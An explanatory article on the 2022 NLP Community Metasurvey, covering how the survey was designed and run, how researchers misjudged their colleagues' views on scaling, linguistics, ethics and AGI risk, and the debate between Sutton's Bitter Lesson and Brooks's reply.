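# The NLP Community Metasurvey: what language researchers believed in 2022 about scaling, understanding and risk

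## How the survey was designed and run

The NLP Community Metasurvey was an opinion survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language. A team led from New York University and the University of Washington ran it in May and June 2022. Respondents marked whether they agreed with 32 statements then debated in the field, such as that private firms had too much influence on research. They also estimated what share of their colleagues would agree. The survey was called a "metasurvey" because of these estimates, which let the team compare what NLP researchers believed with what they thought their colleagues believed.

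The team published two versions of *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, both based on the same answers. The first (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), posted that August, went through the answers statement by statement. The second (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023), which was peer-reviewed, moved most of that discussion to an appendix and added a long section on limitations. The team presented it as a poster under the theme "Reality Check" at the July 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society. In a few places, the figures in the 2023 version's text differ from those in its charts. For example, on the influence of private firms, the text has 74% agreeing and the chart has 77%. The charts are safer to quote because they have a figure for every statement, computed the same way each time.

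Much of the interest in the survey now comes from its date. It closed about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the answers record what specialists thought just before their field changed abruptly. When Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers about those years, the survey came up as a record of the field before that change. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) borrowed from its method for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. They distributed their questionnaire in a similar way and, following the metasurvey, asked respondents how far others in their field shared their notion of intelligence.

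### The field in the spring of 2022

A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next in a passage. By doing this repeatedly, it can write. Most of the models in dispute in 2022 were transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. BERT, a transformer that Google released in October 2018, set a series of records on the field's benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. Samuel Bowman, who later co-wrote the survey, used to check the results people submitted to one benchmark's public ranking. He told Quanta Magazine that more and more of the submissions were old or simple ideas, scaled up. Scaling means increasing computing power, data and model size without changing the method.

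GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020, was more than 100 times the size of its predecessor. Users could give it a task it had not been built for by describing the task in three or four lines of ordinary language. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on the problems that recent doctoral students there had written dissertations about, and concluded that five years' work might now take a month. GPT-3 was still unreliable. Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, judged about two-thirds of the commonsense knowledge it produced to be good, up from near zero for its predecessor. In April 2022, weeks before the survey opened, Google published PaLM, which was about three times the size of GPT-3, and its developers reported that performance was still improving with size. Michael and colleagues credit these two models with reviving discussion of artificial general intelligence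 (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

Both models belonged to companies. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's source code, so academics who wanted to study it had to pay for access to a system they could not inspect. Some of them refused to call that science. Two papers had meanwhile intensified the dispute. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on the form of language could never learn its meaning, and Bender then wrote with Timnit Gebru and others about the dangers of ever-larger language models. Several of the researchers whom Quanta Magazine interviewed remember having to take sides. Bowman's slightly different account is more relevant to the survey. He recalls that the industry groups doing the early work on scaling had never been close to academic NLP, and that the two sides drifted apart because they hardly talked.

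### Why the team asked

When choosing a topic, researchers have to guess what their peers will value, and when writing a paper they have to guess what those peers already accept. Michael and colleagues call these guesses sociological beliefs (beliefs about what the members of one's field believe) and describe several ways wrong ones do damage. Someone early in a career may drop a topic they think is important because they expect reviewers to dismiss it. Others may spend pages defending a position they think is provocative when most readers already hold it. An author may also treat a premise as settled when half the audience rejects it. The argument then fails with that half, and over time groups of researchers can end up talking only to people who share their assumptions.

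Conversation and public discussion are a limited guide to what a field thinks. People talk mostly to those who resemble them, and invited talks, panels and social media give the most room to voices that are already prominent. The team therefore decided to count opinions with a survey, modeled on the PhilPapers surveys of professional philosophers. They stated explicitly that the results would describe opinion without settling any of the disputes.

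### From controversies to statements

The team began with a long list of possible questions. They wanted issues that people in the field often discussed and publicly disagreed about. They also wanted researchers to have a sense of what their colleagues believed on each issue, either because they thought their own view was daring and held by a minority or because they took it for granted. Knowing colleagues' opinions better also had to help researchers communicate. The team voted on the list, kept roughly the top 30, chose an agree/disagree format and began testing. The revised survey had 32 statements in six sections.

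| Section of the questionnaire | Statements | One of them, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| State of the Field | 6 | Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value |
| Scale, Inductive Bias, and Adjacent Fields | 4 | Scaled-up existing techniques will be enough for practically any important NLP problem |
| AGI and Major Risks | 4 | AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century |
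| Language Understanding | 3 | A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense |
| Promising Research Programs | 7 | The field focuses too much on benchmark performance |
| Ethics | 8 | Governments should regulate NLP systems |

(An inductive bias is an assumption built into a learning system that makes it favour some solutions before it has seen any data.)

Julian Michael, the first author, ran six pilot rounds in February and March 2022 with about 26 people from computer science and linguistics departments, mostly in the United States. They filled in a draft of the survey and then joined a group video call, where Michael asked which questions seemed leading, what might make them refuse to answer or give up halfway, and whether they could tell its purpose. The team changed the instructions and the wording in response.

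These pilots were more important than usual because the people choosing the statements had views of their own. Michael had published a paper-length rebuttal of Bender and Koller's argument in 2020, and Bowman had come to think that scale would largely determine how far language models went. Michael and colleagues report that they deliberately piloted the survey with groups of different leanings, some closer to AI ethics and some to machine learning. This was a reasonable check on slanted wording but a weaker one on the selection of topics, because the vote on which controversies to include came before the first pilot.

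The statements are blunt and one-sided, which can sway answers. A common remedy is to show half the respondents the statement and the other half its negation. The team decided against this because it would have complicated the analysis, and because they doubted that the two halves would mirror each other. People who disagree with a claim do not always agree with its opposite. The team accepted the risk that the framing would influence some answers. Respondents saw each statement in full, without the short labels used in the published charts, which are often much stronger than the statements themselves. For example, the statement labeled "LMs understand language" was about what some text-only model could do, given enough data and computing power.

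### Answering

Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each statement. The survey had no neutral option because the team wanted people to work out which side they were on. The two weak answers covered even a slight leaning, and the instructions gave "depends, leaning positive/negative" as an example.

Respondents who could not take a side at all had three other options. "Insufficiently informed on the issue" was for people who did not know the subject well enough to have an opinion. "Question is ill-posed" was for those who rejected the choice between agreeing and disagreeing, or who could not find a coherent reading of the statement. "Prefer not to say" was for anyone uncomfortable with the other answers.

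Agreement is the share of respondents who answered "agree" or "weakly agree", excluding those who opted out of the statement. If 100 people see a statement, 10 opt out and 45 agree, agreement is 45/90, or 50%. Excluding opt-outs usually changes the figure only slightly, since the opt-out rate was below 20% for every statement and below 10% for three-quarters of them. Combining firm and weak answers matters more when interpreting the figures. For example, 30% agreed that funding and jobs in NLP would fall by at least half from their peak within ten years, but only 7% chose "agree" rather than "weakly agree".

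Michael and colleagues left "AGI" and "understand" undefined because any definition would have seemed wrong to some respondents, and a definition of understanding could have settled the dispute in advance. They asked respondents to use each word in the sense they thought the field should give it. As a result, two people with the same view of what language models do can answer differently because they mean different things by "understand", and readers can't tell from an agreement figure whether respondents disagree about the word or about the models. The team considered the disagreement over words worth measuring too. Many respondents complained in the comments that they would have preferred a fixed definition, but only 3–5% called any of the statements about understanding ill-posed.

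### Predicting

The first section, "State of the Field", opened with the statement "Private firms have too much influence in guiding the trajectory of the field." Below it were the four answers and, grouped under "Other", the three options for neither agreeing nor disagreeing. Five more statements followed in the same form.

The six statements then appeared again as the rows of a grid, with five bands as its columns: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% and 80–100%. For each statement, respondents answered a meta-question by predicting how many people in the field would agree. For the statement about private firms, they picked the band for the percentage of "community members" who would mark "agree" or "weakly agree", out of those who took a side. They could skip a row, though the team urged them to guess, and they could leave comments in a box at the end of the section. At the end of the questionnaire,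 they rated their confidence in their predictions.

The survey used "community members" to mean its target population, people who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at the core ACL venues, which were conferences and journals listed by name in the instructions. With a vaguer phrase such as "NLP researchers", each respondent would have had a different group in mind. The instructions gave the number of community members as about 5,650, while the published count is 6,323, but this difference should hardly affect a guess in percentages.

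The team calculated predicted agreement for each statement by replacing each respondent's chosen band with its midpoint and taking the average. If half the respondents choose 40–60% and half choose 60–80%, predicted agreement is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 60%. This method counts predictions of 41% and 59% both as 50%, and it cannot produce an average below 10% or above 90%. Since a midpoint is at most ten points from any number in its band, the rounding can shift an average by no more than ten points. It could therefore account for a small gap between predicted and actual agreement, but not one of 20 or 30 points. The comparison is also weaker because respondents made predictions about the whole target population, while the team could check them only against the part of it that responded.

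One further question, in a different format, asked respondents where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from: hardware and data scaling, algorithmic improvements, data procurement and labelling, problem formulation and task design, or something else. Respondents also ranked these five answers by how popular they expected each to be. A fifth of them put "Other" first, although hardly anyone had chosen it. Michael and colleagues assumed that these people had ranked the list backwards, and therefore reversed their rankings. This correction did not change the main trends.

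### Recruitment and response

The questionnaire took about 20 minutes and was open to anyone doing NLP research. The team emailed the ACL membership list, posted on Twitter (other users shared the first post more than 100 times) and wrote in the Slack channels of several labs and in a larger one left over from the ACL's 2020 conference. Four team members handed out flyers and stickers at the 2022 conference in Dublin. To reach senior people, the team sent personal invitations to 568 authors with at least eight qualifying papers since 2019. One member also shared the survey on WeChat, hoping for more answers from China. For each completed response, the team promised $10 to whichever of four charities the respondent chose. They paid out $4,570, or $10 for everyone who completed the survey except the 23 who named no charity.

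Of the respondents, 37% had last heard of the survey through Twitter, 21% through the ACL's email, 19% through other mailing lists and messaging channels, 15% by word of mouth, and only 3% through an advertisement at the conference in Dublin. These figures do not support the account of Liam Dugan, then a student and first-time conference attendee, who told Quanta Magazine that the team gave out a large part of the survey there. With so many respondents coming through Twitter and the team's own contacts, the sample leans towards some parts of the field, especially the United States.

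The survey was completed by 480 people. Of these, 327 (68%) reported the two recent papers required to be in the target population, and the published results cover only them. Michael and colleagues counted 6,323 eligible authors in the ACL Anthology, the society's online archive of papers, so the response rate was about 5%. Surveys of this kind seldom get more responses. Højer and colleagues had 303 complete responses from a call that went well beyond NLP, and Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, had 155 to analyse after seven months of data collection.

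## What researchers thought their colleagues believed

A researcher can read every paper on a subject and still be badly wrong about what colleagues believe, because papers present arguments without counting how many people accept them. The philosophers who run the PhilPapers surveys worried that whole fields could make this mistake. In a passage that Michael and colleagues quote, the philosophers suggest that a field's received wisdom, the view its members feel free to take for granted, may reflect "what most people think most people think" rather than what most people think.

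### Misjudging a group

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when members of a group privately reject a view but believe that most of the others hold it. Student drinking is the usual example. In four studies, college students believed that they were less comfortable with drinking on campus than the average student was, which cannot be true of the average student. In one of these studies, men's attitudes moved over a semester towards the norm they had imagined, while women's did not. A mistaken belief about a group can therefore become partly true. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) attribute student drinking to this kind of social influence, which pressures students to behave more and more alike.

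The false consensus effect is the opposite tendency, in which people overestimate how many others share their view. In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Ross, Greene and House reported four studies in which people judged their own responses to be relatively common and to reveal relatively little about a person's character. The effect can appear whatever the true figure is. If supporters of regulating NLP guess that 55% of their colleagues favour regulation, and opponents guess 30%, each side gives a higher estimate for its own view than the other side does.

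A sociological belief can also be wrong simply because the respondent is guessing. Someone who has never wondered what colleagues think about preprints, for example, will probably guess wrong.

### What philosophers expected of each other

The PhilPapers Metasurvey of November 2009 gave the NLP team the idea of asking for predictions. Philosophers could answer a main survey of 30 questions, each with two to four possible answers, such as theism or atheism. Separately, they could estimate what percentage of their peers would give each answer. According to PhilPapers, the online philosophy database that ran both questionnaires, 727 people made estimates, 210 of them graduate students.

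The errors published in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) are based on a smaller group of 216 Metasurvey respondents, all from the target population of faculty at 99 leading departments. Bourget and Chalmers first removed answers such as "undecided" and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%, because respondents had greatly underestimated how often philosophers decline to choose.

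In *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, an early commentary, Bourget and Chalmers wrote that the average estimate was off by 20 points or more on many questions. In the table they later published, however, only two answers were off by that much. Respondents expected 68% to call aesthetic value subjective, but 46% did. They expected an even split on whether there is a real distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is, but 71% thought there is. Five more estimates were off by between 17 and 20 points, all of them underestimates of a majority view. On four of the 30 questions, the answer with the highest average estimate was not the most popular one.

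Bourget and Chalmers also looked for false consensus and found what seems to be its reverse. Philosophers underestimated the popularity of their own answers by 2.5 points on average and overestimated opposing answers by 1.4. False consensus could still be present, because philosophers are more likely to hold popular answers, which the group tended to underestimate. They would therefore underestimate their own answers on average even if each answer's supporters guessed higher than its opponents did. Supporters may in fact have guessed higher, since the people with the most accurate estimates tended, weakly, to hold the views that the group had underestimated most.

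*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a second survey, from 2020, with 100 questions and a much wider population. According to the paper, the survey asked philosophers about their views, orientation and background but not for predictions of their colleagues' views, so it cannot show whether they had learned from their errors in 2009. Among later surveys of AI researchers, the one by Højer and colleagues kept a small part of the idea of asking for predictions.

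### The predictions for all 32 statements

For the NLP survey, the prediction gap is average predicted agreement minus actual agreement, so a positive gap means that respondents overestimated support for a view. The average can be off by 23 points even if half the respondents chose the correct band. For example, 88% agreed that the field focuses too much on benchmarks. Suppose half the respondents had correctly chosen the highest of the five bands and the rest had been spread evenly over the other four. With each band replaced by its midpoint (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90), average predicted agreement would be 0.5 × 90 + 0.125 × (70 + 50 + 30 + 10) = 65%, and the gap would be 65 − 88 = −23 points. The real average was also 65%, but the answers may have been distributed differently.

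The table gives the charted percentages, with the most overestimated view at the top. The gaps are differences between rounded figures.

| Statement, in brief | Agreed (%) | Predicted (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up existing techniques will be enough for practically any important NLP problem | 17 | 47 | +30 |
| Better data and accuracy could in principle solve the main ethical problems of current systems | 25 | 47 | +22 |
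| Text-only tests can in principle measure how well a model understands language | 36 | 47 | +11 |
| NLP funding and jobs will fall by at least half within 10 years | 30 | 38 | +8 |
| Building systems to predict psychological characteristics is inherently unethical | 48 | 55 | +7 |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 36 | 37 | +1 |
| Most recent research on model architectures is on the wrong track | 37 | 38 | +1 |
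| Recent large-scale modelling is a significant step towards AGI | 57 | 57 | 0 |
| Understanding AGI, with its risks and benefits, should be a significant priority | 58 | 56 | −2 |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51 | 49 | −2 |
| Releasing a system that people can easily use for harm is unethical | 59 | 57 | −2 |
| The carbon footprint of training large models should be a major concern | 60 | 58 | −2 |
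| Most recent research on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track | 41 | 37 | −4 |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41 | 35 | −6 |
| A model trained on images or other data as well as text could understand language | 67 | 60 | −7 |
| Most recent research on interpreting black-box models is on the wrong track | 42 | 35 | −7 |
| NLP funding and jobs will fall by at least half within 30 years | 62 | 51 | −11 |
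| Anonymous review justifies limits on circulating papers under review | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 50 | 38 | −12 |
| Some important problems will require strong inductive biases designed by experts | 51 | 37 | −14 |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72 | 58 | −14 |
| Most recent research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50 | 36 | −14 |
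| Ethical considerations can conflict with scientific progress | 74 | 59 | −15 |
| Private firms have too much influence on the field | 77 | 61 | −16 |
| Automation could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73 | 57 | −16 |
| NLP research has been good for the world overall | 89 | 73 | −16 |
| NLP research will be good for the world overall | 87 | 71 | −16 |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67 | 48 | −19 |
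| One of the five most-cited systems of 2030 will clearly draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 61 | 42 | −19 |
| Industry will produce the most-cited papers of the next 10 years | 86 | 64 | −22 |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark performance | 88 | 65 | −23 |
| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82 | 53 | −29 |

Respondents were roughly right about how the statements ranked by agreement. The correlation between predicted and actual agreement was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and they correctly expected the most agreement with the statement that NLP research has done good. They were much worse at judging how lopsided opinion was. The average gap between predicted and actual agreement was about 12 percentage points, in either direction.

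Respondents' average prediction of agreement was on the wrong side of 50% for five statements. In the most striking case, 67% agreed that most published NLP research was of dubious scientific value, but the average prediction was 48%. If those who agreed made predictions similar to everyone else's, a two-thirds majority believed it was a slight minority, which is the closest the survey comes to pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense.

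The charts average the predictions of supporters and opponents together, but the figures for scaling maximalism are extreme enough to partly separate the two groups. Of those who took a side, 17% agreed with it. If all of them had predicted the maximum of 90%, they would have contributed 0.17 × 90, or about 15 points, to the average prediction of 47. The other 83% must have contributed at least the remaining 32 points, which means their own average prediction was at least 38%. (This assumes that opting out and skipping rows did not much change the mix of supporters and opponents.) On average, then, people who rejected scaling maximalism thought it at least twice as popular as it was, so false consensus among its supporters cannot explain the gap.

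The average prediction could be close to actual agreement even when many respondents were far off. On government regulation, the average prediction was 35% and actual agreement was 41%, but 31% of respondents chose the lowest band, 0–20%, so the others must have averaged about 46%. On drawing more on neighbouring sciences, only 11% chose the band that contained the actual figure.

### Guessing near the middle

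Michael and colleagues point out that respondents who were unsure may have guessed near 50%, which would make the average guesses too low for popular views and too high for unpopular ones. They leave this as a caveat, but the table has enough data for a rough test. The results below come from that test, not from their paper.

Measure every percentage by its distance from 50. If respondents had known exactly what their colleagues thought, predicted and actual distances would be equal. If they had known nothing and always guessed 50%, the predicted distance would be zero. The least-squares line through the point (50, 50), meaning the line that makes the squared misses as small as possible, has the slope

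Σ(actual − 50)(predicted − 50) ÷ Σ(actual − 50)² = 5,149 ÷ 13,185 ≈ 0.39.

Predictions were thus about 0.39 times as far from 50% as the true figures were. For a view that 88% held, the line gives 50 + 0.39 × 38, or 65%, which is what respondents predicted for the statement on benchmarks. For the statement on industry's share of the most-cited papers, it gives 64%, which also matches the prediction. Both predictions were more than 20 points too low, as expected for opinions this one-sided.

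Only 17% of respondents agreed with the statement on scaling, but on average they predicted that 47% would. The line gives 37% for that level of agreement, so about 10 points of the 30-point overestimate are left over, the largest excess for any view. Predictions about linguistics and inductive bias fell below the line, by 12 points on explicit linguistic structure, 13 on expert-designed biases, and 12 on whether linguistics or cognitive science would inspire a leading system. Opinion on the first two was almost evenly divided, so guesses near the middle should have been nearly correct on average.

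The charts show that research on explainable models was noticeably more divisive than respondents expected, although Michael and colleagues single out only linguistic structure and inductive bias. Half the respondents thought most explainability research was on the wrong track, but the average prediction was 36%, and this 14-point underestimate was the largest of all. Predictions about interpreting black-box models and government regulation were each about 12 points too low, so linguistics was not the only subject on which respondents underestimated agreement. In the scaling and linguistics results, respondents expected their colleagues to be more committed to scale, and less to linguistic theory, than those who answered the survey were.

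The method somewhat affects the sizes of these gaps but not their directions. Fitting a line that need not pass through (50, 50) allows for the general tendency to underestimate agreement. This leaves an excess of 14 points for scaling maximalism and shortfalls of 9 to 11 points for the three statements on linguistics and inductive bias. A significance test would be inappropriate because the team picked the statements for being controversial rather than at random, and the statements aren't independent, since people who held one view about scale tended to hold others.

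The line fits several explanations for why guesses were pulled toward the middle. Researchers may not have known their colleagues' views, or they may have sincerely believed that every public dispute is evenly matched. Ordinary error also pulls the average guess inwards near the ends of the scale, since someone who misjudges a view held by 88% can overestimate it by at most 12 points. The cause matters little to a researcher deciding how hard to argue that benchmarks receive too much attention. Anyone who expected a third of the audience to object would be preparing for many more opponents than there were.

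Average predictions were within two points of the truth on the importance of AGI and on whether a text-only model could understand language. Michael and colleagues infer that the community has a good sense of how controversial both questions are. But the field split near 50% on both, so people with no information who guessed near 50% would also have scored well. The predictions on catastrophe (37% predicted, 36% actual) and research on architectures (38% predicted, 37% actual) are better evidence of knowledge, because the true figures are further from 50%.

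Philosophers' estimates leaned the same way, but less strongly, with the same calculation giving a slope of 0.54 for the 21 PhilPapers questions with two answers. Differences in method may partly explain this. The philosophers had volunteered for a separate, more demanding questionnaire. Bourget and Chalmers offered no prize for accuracy, to avoid encouraging guesses from people who had no idea, whereas the NLP team urged its respondents to guess.

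Respondents to the NLP survey could not hedge by guessing 50% when they predicted how their colleagues would rank the likely sources of the next decade's advances. They expected hardware and data scaling to be the most popular answer. Problem formulation and task design (deciding what systems should do and how to pose the problem) came first with 33%, though only 12% had expected it to. The rankings are noisy, but they support the view that respondents overestimated their colleagues' faith in scale in particular.

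### Loud voices, industry colleagues and easy agreement

Michael and colleagues suspect that social media distorted researchers' sense of what others in the field believed. About three-quarters of respondents followed NLP discussion on Twitter, and a distortion there would fit their overestimate of support for scaling maximalism at a time when large models were in the news. Michael and colleagues also suggest that pessimists about NLP's effect on the world, and opponents of the anonymity rules, were more prominent in public than their numbers justified.

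Once it is known whether respondents overestimated or underestimated a view, it is usually possible to find a vocal group to explain the error. Where respondents underestimated how critical their colleagues were of NLP research, the NLP Community Metasurvey proposes that critics kept quiet, or that people dismissed the vocal ones as unrepresentative. These explanations are all plausible, but the survey cannot test them because it measured only opinions and predictions. Comparing the predictions of respondents who followed NLP on Twitter with those of the 21% who did not would be a start, but the paper does not include this comparison. Philosophers also underestimated majorities in 2009, in a field with different arguments, and this counts somewhat against Twitter as the main explanation.

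Another suggestion is that respondents pictured more colleagues from industry than answered the survey. Academics made up 73% of the sample and people in industry 22%, and 82% of academics thought private firms had too much influence, against 58% of people in industry. A mixture of the two groups would agree at the predicted rate of 61% only if seven-eighths of it came from industry, and few respondents can have imagined a field like that. Even an all-industry field would not explain the prediction that 53% would favour drawing more on neighbouring sciences, since 68% of industry respondents did.

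Respondents may still have misjudged the opinions of people in industry rather than their number. Michael and colleagues also raise industry as a possible factor in the scaling predictions, but they did not ask what mix of colleagues respondents had in mind. Nor did they know how many academics and industry researchers were in the target population. If industry researchers were underrepresented among the respondents, part of each gap between predicted and measured opinion comes from an error in the measurement rather than the prediction.

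Survey respondents also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a habit known as acquiescence. If NLP researchers did this without expecting it of their colleagues, they would generally underestimate agreement. They underestimated it on 24 of the 32 statements, overestimated it on seven and matched it on one. On average, 57% agreed with a statement, about 7 points more than predicted. However, most statements had majority support, so the pull of predictions toward the middle would by itself produce an average shortfall of 4.5 points. Acquiescence, or anything else that made predictions generally too low, could account for the remaining 2 to 3 points. This split is only approximate, because acquiescence may have created some of the majorities. Acquiescence cannot explain why respondents overestimated support for scaling maximalism. If some of the 17% who agreed with it did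 so out of habit, real support was even lower and the overestimate even larger.

The NLP Community Metasurvey defends comparing answers with predictions on the grounds that vague wording should affect both equally. This is reasonable for a word like "plausible", which respondents read in the same sentence both times. It does not address acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which changes the answers but affects the predictions only if respondents anticipate it.

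### Confidence and accuracy

Michael and colleagues report that the respondents who were completely confident in their predictions, about 5% of the total or some 15 people, had the largest average error, 20.9 points. Those who were only slightly confident had the smallest, 18.5 points, and also left fewer rows blank (5% against 11%). The difference in error between these two groups was statistically significant, but the completely confident group did not differ significantly from any other. These results suggest that confidence was no guide to accuracy, though with so few completely confident respondents, they do not show that confidence makes people worse judges. The team had considered discarding the less confident predictions but kept them all.

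Someone who ticked 40–60% for every statement without reading any of them would have had an average error of 16.6 points, counting each answer as 50%, which is smaller than the error of the typical member of even the best group. The average of everyone's predictions did better, missing by 12 points, because individual errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On the PhilPapers questions with two answers, individual philosophers did slightly better than blind guessing. Their average error works out at 16.5 points, compared with 17.4 for someone who always said 50%.

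### The surprisingly popular rule

Some researchers also use predictions of this kind to find out which answer to a question is correct. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if a majority rejects it. Their rule is meant for factual questions on which a minority knows something the majority does not.

An invented example shows why the method can work. Suppose 100 people are asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and 60 wrongly say yes and predict that 90% will agree with them. The other 40 know that the capital is Canberra and that the mistake is common, so they predict that 60% will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78%, which leaves 22% for "no". Because 40% actually said no, "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. The method depends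 on the informed people understanding the error of the uninformed, while the uninformed do not suspect that anyone knows better.

On scaling maximalism, respondents expected 47% to agree and therefore 53% to disagree, but 83% disagreed. Because disagreement was 30 points more popular than predicted, the rule would select the view that scaling up existing techniques will not be enough. An ordinary majority vote would select the same view.

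Michael and colleagues do not treat such answers as evidence of truth. Many of the statements concern what researchers ought to do, which has no answer that an informed minority could know. Others are forecasts that reach decades ahead. Researchers have tested the rule on predictions of future events, including the results of American football games, and Michael and colleagues describe the findings as positive but more mixed than for settled facts. They still think the surprises deserve an explanation.

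The rule would also add little in this survey. It overturns the majority view on only three statements, about text generation, interpreting black-box models and government regulation. In each case respondents underestimated support for the minority view by 7 points or less, which is within the error that the 20-point bands can introduce. Otherwise the rule mostly matches the vote, because respondents underestimated support for 19 of the 20 views that more than half of them held. If they had known nothing about their colleagues and predicted 50% for every statement, the rule would have picked the majority view every time.

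## Whether scaling existing methods is enough

Only 17% of respondents agreed with the statement that Michael and colleagues call scaling maximalism. The statement included several conditions, so a researcher could expect larger models to keep improving for decades and still disagree with it. The low figure therefore doesn't show that most respondents opposed scaling.

### What the statement claimed

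The statement began by assuming whatever computing power and data "could come to exist this century". This was its most generous part, because respondents could imagine the best machines anyone might build by 2100. But the resources were still limited, and someone who thought scaling would work with unlimited text might doubt that people would ever write enough of it, especially in languages with few speakers.

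The method in the statement was "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques", which excluded anything invented after the spring of 2022. A respondent who thought NLP needed bigger models and one new way of training them had to disagree, even if they expected nine-tenths of the progress to come from size. Respondents could agree and still expect researchers to keep inventing methods, but they had to believe that new methods were unnecessary, which people who invent them for a living may be reluctant to accept.

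Respondents were asked whether they agreed that existing techniques "will be sufficient". Other statements in the survey used weaker wording, such as that an AI catastrophe was "plausible" or that linguistics or cognitive science was "likely" to inspire a leading system. Someone who gave existing techniques a 40% chance of being enough could have called their success plausible, but had no reason to agree with this statement.

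The phrase "practically solve" set a slightly lower standard, since a system presumably need not be perfect if people can rely on it for the job. The full statement still covered "any important real-world problem or application in NLP", without exception. In the chart label, "Scaling solves practically any important problem", the word "practically" modifies "any" instead of "solve", which leaves room for exceptions.

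The claim that scaling can solve every important problem is false if even one problem is an exception. Suppose a researcher lists 20 important problems and gives scaling a 95% chance of solving each. If the chances are independent, the probability that scaling solves all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the researcher should disagree with the claim. The chances would not really be independent, and the true figure would be higher, because whatever let scaling solve one hard problem would probably help with others. Still, the 83% who disagreed needed to believe only that at least one important problem would probably require something new, or more resources than could become available this century.

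### Sutton's argument

Michael and colleagues describe the statement as a strong version of the "Bitter Lesson", a phrase from a short essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually prove most effective, by a large margin.

The reasoning is partly economic. The price of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially, but researchers plan each project as if their computing power will stay fixed. Under that assumption, the obvious way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the task. But over a period only slightly longer than one project, far more computation becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it performs better.

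The rest of Sutton's case is historical. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. About 20 years later, a program succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games it played against itself. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, systems with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical systems that did much more computation. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed features with neural networks. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge always helps at first and pleases the researcher, but that progress then levels off. The knowledge also makes a method more complicated and harder to scale, and researchers who work on it have less time for methods that rely on more computation.

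The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He attacked the economic premise, arguing that Moore's law was slowing. Some computer architects reported that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year towards twenty. Power was also a problem, since a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for computing, compared with 20 for a human brain. He added that only very large companies could pay to train many of the networks of the day.

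The slowdown weakened the argument less than Brooks expected, because a company can train one model on many chips and buy more of them. But progress then depends on spending, and Brooks was right about who could afford it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might pass from human-level to superhuman ability, raises the same worry. It suggests that the central question about scaling may be whether anyone can sustain it long enough, since money, technology and natural resources would all have to grow by many orders of magnitude.

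Brooks also argued that the winning systems relied on human knowledge. People designed the networks that label images to apply the same small filter at every position, so that an object learned in one corner is recognisable in another. Brooks argued that a network left to discover this from examples would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn. Sutton's essay mentions this design as a minimal one, so the two disagree partly about how much built-in structure counts as minimal. The design is also a difficulty for the idea that human knowledge and computation compete, because here the knowledge let networks learn with less computation.

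Brooks complained more broadly that researchers had only shifted human effort elsewhere. One vision system read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit, a mistake people don't make because they know stop signs are red. Engineers could correct this by collecting and labelling a huge number of images, but they would then be putting their own knowledge into the labels. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks scaling makes human ingenuity unnecessary. Sutton did not quite think so. He wanted people to build general methods of discovery into AI systems instead of the discoveries themselves.

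Brooks did not mention another weakness, the choice of examples. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and check its own results. Speech recognition can be checked against transcripts. Success on these tasks is weaker evidence about tasks with no simple way to score the result, such as writing a fair summary of a dispute.

Someone can accept the whole of the Bitter Lesson and still reject the survey's statement. Sutton claims that methods that use computation will beat methods that do not, but even the best available method can fail. He also recommends search and learning as broad families of methods, without suggesting that researchers have already found the right ones. In speech recognition, for example, the statistical systems of the 1970s used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a sequence of unseen states, and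 deep learning later overtook them. Both victories fit the Bitter Lesson, but a researcher who had predicted that scaling up hidden Markov models would be enough would have backed the wrong technique. Michael and colleagues infer from the 17% that NLP researchers had "bought into" the lesson far less than they thought. The survey cannot show that, because no question covered Sutton's weaker claim.

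### Enough, useful or overvalued

Later in the questionnaire, 72% agreed that the field "focuses too much on scaling up machine learning models", against an average prediction of 58%. The statement is about how researchers were dividing their time and money in 2022, so someone could agree with it and still think that scaling works extremely well. If a few rich companies are already scaling as fast as they can, other groups may do more good by working on something else. Respondents who agreed also tended to think that private firms had too much influence.

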